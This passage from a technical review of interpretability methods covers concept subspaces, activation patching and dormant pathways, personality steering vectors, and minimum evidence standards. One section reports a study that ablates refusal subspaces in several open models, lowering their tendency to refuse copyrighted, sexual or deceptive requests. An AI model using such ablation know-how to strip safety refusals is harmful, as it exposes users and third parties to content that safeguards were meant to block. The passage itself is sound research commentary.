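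The results were weaker in smaller models. On Qwen2.5 3B, random subspaces often matched or beat the conceptual one. Xu and colleagues suggest that small models rely less on this kind of structure. But the subspace for the 3B model had 1,537 of 2,048 dimensions, so a random subspace of the same size contains 75% of a vector's squared length on average, compared with 14% for the 70B model. This makes the random control harder to beat there, which may explain part of the apparent effect of scale.

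### A 73-dimensional subspace at layer 30

*In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* tested a much smaller subspace in Llama-3-8B. Each prompt gave 12 examples of a relation, such as country and capital, and then a new query. The study used 34 relations, with 90 queries each. Patching the whole activation had almost no effect before layer 15 and worked best near the end of the network, so the study used layer 30 of 32.

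To find the subspace, the study computed the cross-covariance between the activations and the output vectors of the correct answers. The model uses an output vector to score each possible next token. The top 68 to 73 singular directions explained 98% of the squared cross-covariance. The study then patched activations from runs with good examples into runs without them.

| Patched part | Accuracy | Share of gap recovered |
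|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |

With good examples and no patching, accuracy was 66.0%. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 45-dimensional subspace recovered 83.7% of the gap.

In a swap test, the study patched in the activation for the same entity under a different relation. The model's prediction followed the new relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace and 3.3% for a subspace from an unrelated task. To control for edit size, the study also added noise of equal length inside or outside the subspace. On queries the model had originally answered correctly, noise about twice the length of the activation reduced accuracy to just over 20% when added inside the subspace and to about two thirds when added outside it.

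These results are good evidence that the subspace affects the output, but it is less clear that the subspace carries the relation. The study fitted the subspace to the answers' output vectors, near the end of the network, where the model may already have worked out the answer. A patch for France could therefore carry "Paris" rather than "capital of". The swap test cannot distinguish the two, because both predict the same answer for the same entity. Patching from Japan into France would be more informative, since the output should still be "Paris" if the subspace carries the relation, but "Tokyo" if it carries the answer.

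The dimensions outside the subspace also carried some useful information. In a separate test, the study ran the model without examples and added either the part of the change from 12 examples that lay inside the subspace or the part that lay outside it. The inside part gave about 66% accuracy and the outside part gave 58%, compared with 75% when the model saw all 12 examples.

### How a patch can activate a dormant pathway

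Even a successful patch may not show how the model normally works. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only the third coordinate carries the signal. The first is disconnected, meaning it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

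We now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant coordinates. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their difference is (4, 0, 4). Projecting the difference onto this direction gives (2, 2, 0), so the patched activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the input 5, although the patch leaves the third coordinate unchanged. The patch takes the difference in the disconnected coordinate and adds half of it to the dormant one. Patching either of these two coordinates alone doesn't change the output.

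This direction also passes two of the other tests. Ablating it changes the output from x to 0, and keeping only this direction leaves the output at x. A random direction would usually do worse on these tests, so the random control doesn't reveal the problem.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and stops just before naming the person John hands a bottle of milk to, the model continues with "Mary". The researchers trained directions so that patching along them would make the model choose the wrong name, as if the two names had been swapped. In the table, a reduction of 100% means the patched model favours neither name on average.

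| Patched at layer 8 | Reduction in log odds of the right name | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

If a direction works as claimed, removing the part of it that cannot affect the output should make little difference. The residual-stream direction largely kept its effect after this removal, but the MLP direction lost most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP did not help, which is another sign that the model doesn't normally use the MLP for this purpose.

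### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. Several of them had developed the training method used in the GPT-2 experiment. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction may have a disconnected part.

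Their main example is the third coordinate of the tiny network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of (0, 0, 1) that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the correct direction fails the check.

The failure depends on the vector's length. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the full effect. Wu and colleagues mistakenly state that rescaling would make the result worse. But the misleading direction also recovers its full effect after rescaling, because its connected part points the same way. The check therefore can't separate good from bad directions in this network, with or without rescaling. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP has 768 outputs instead of one.

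Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak, because the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of predictions. A large percentage reduction in log odds can be trivial. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log odds halve but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one prediction, so three with an effect of this size could together change it.

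In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that this training may only find a direction that produces one answer. They say researchers should train on many examples and test on others.

The two groups disagree less about what to do. Both find the name information in the residual stream and very little in the MLP. To detect a dormant pathway, a researcher can patch the whole component, remove the disconnected part, and check whether the patched coordinates take values that occur on ordinary inputs. In the tiny network, the second coordinate becomes 2 after the patch, although it is 0 for every real input.

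### Perpendicular directions and side effects

A subspace can pass all these tests and still affect other concepts. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, examined this with steering vectors for the Big Five personality traits in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They compared the original vectors with five adjusted versions. The strictest method adjusts all five vectors together to make every pair perpendicular (cosines below 10⁻⁸).

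They steered the model up and down on each trait, asked it interview questions, and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the absolute difference between the scores for steering up and steering down, averaged over the five steering vectors.

| Steering vectors | Target trait | Most affected other trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama, perpendicular | 3.1 | 2.9 |
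| Ministral, original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral, perpendicular | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Making the vectors perpendicular reduced the largest side effects only slightly. On Llama, steering towards openness raised openness by 2.9 points, but it raised extraversion by 3.0 and lowered neuroticism by 3.0. The perpendicular vectors also produced less fluent text than the original vectors.

Some of this overlap may come from the traits themselves, because a reader may well judge an anxious answer less agreeable whatever happens inside the model. Comparing the results with human ratings of ordinary text, trait by trait, would show how much overlap to expect.

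After Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which removes overlaps one vector at a time, steering Llama towards conscientiousness lowered the trait by 3.0 points instead of raising it. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order of the vectors. But they report a signal retention of −1.00 for one vector, which suggests that it was exactly reversed, and Gram–Schmidt cannot reverse a vector. The software probably returned the vector with its sign flipped, as PCA software can.

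Perpendicular steering vectors can interfere even in a linear model, because the direction that adds a concept can differ from the direction a later layer uses to read it. Suppose (1, 0) adds openness, (0, 1) adds extraversion, and a later layer reads extraversion along (0.6, 0.8). Adding one unit of openness then raises the extraversion reading by 0.6. The openness vector would have to be perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8) to leave that reading unchanged.

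Nonlinear layers create interactions that no choice of fixed directions can rule out. For example, if a and b are the amounts of two concepts along perpendicular axes and a neuron computes max(0, a + b − 1), raising a from 0 to 1 doesn't change the output when b = 0 but raises it by 1 when b = 1. RMSNorm also links perpendicular coordinates, because an edit that lengthens the activation along one axis shrinks the other coordinates after normalization.

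*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) accounts for these interactions by training each steering vector on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted. Without this step, the model matched several target traits at once much less often. The method also produced higher personality scores than ordinary steering at the same perplexity.

### Removing one kind of refusal affects the others

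In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects between five kinds of request that models refuse, including requests for copyrighted, sexual or deceptive material. For each kind, they found a two-dimensional subspace from pairs of prompts, one telling the model to comply and the other telling it to follow its safety policies. They then ablated one subspace at a time and measured the change in the log odds of refusing.

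They measured overlap after removing the two directions most correlated with the decision to refuse, but ablated the subspaces with those directions included.

| Model | Overlap between kinds | Effect on same kind | Average effect on other kinds | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.27 | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

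Ablating one kind's subspace affected the other kinds almost as much as its own. This is not very surprising, since every subspace could include the shared decision to refuse. The random subspaces matched the learned ones in k but not in edit size, so the ratios of learned to random effects (147 to 319) overstate the importance of direction.

The subspaces may not be specific to each kind of request. Sharma and colleagues centred the differences between paired prompts, which removes the instruction's average effect, as in the centring trap. They report mean overlaps of 0.69, 0.40 and 0.33 on resampled data as evidence of stability, but on Llama and Mistral these are hardly higher than the overlaps between different kinds of request.

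Overlap between subspaces did not predict the side effects of ablation well. Its correlation with the size of the effect was 0.43 on Llama, 0.16 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. The effects also depended on which subspace was ablated, although overlap is symmetric. On Gemma, ablating the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of sexual or harmful requests, but ablating the subspaces for those requests had little effect on refusals of deceptive ones.

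Larger subspaces were less selective. On Gemma, increasing the subspace from one dimension to three doubled the effect on the same kind of request, from 2.1 to 4.2, but more than quadrupled the effect on other kinds, from 1.2 to 5.1. Sharma and colleagues suggest that shared dimensions explain why making steering vectors perpendicular often fails to prevent side effects, but they did not test perpendicular vectors.

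### The minimum evidence for an isolated concept

A claim to have isolated a concept should come with at least the following:

1. The model, layer, token position and k, with results on examples that played no part in choosing them.
2. The effects of ablating, keeping and patching the subspace on behaviour that depends on the concept.
3. The same measurements for random subspaces, ordinary principal components and an unrelated concept's subspace, with equal k and equal edit size.
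4. A check for dormant pathways, especially if training selected the subspace for its effect on the output.
5. A transfer to a new context in which the concept and the original answer predict different outputs.
6. The effects on related concepts and on general ability.

A probe alone supports only the claim that the subspace predicts the concept. Successful patching also supports the claim that the subspace can control the concept. The other tests on the list are needed to support the claims that the model normally uses this subspace and that the subspace contains little besides the concept.
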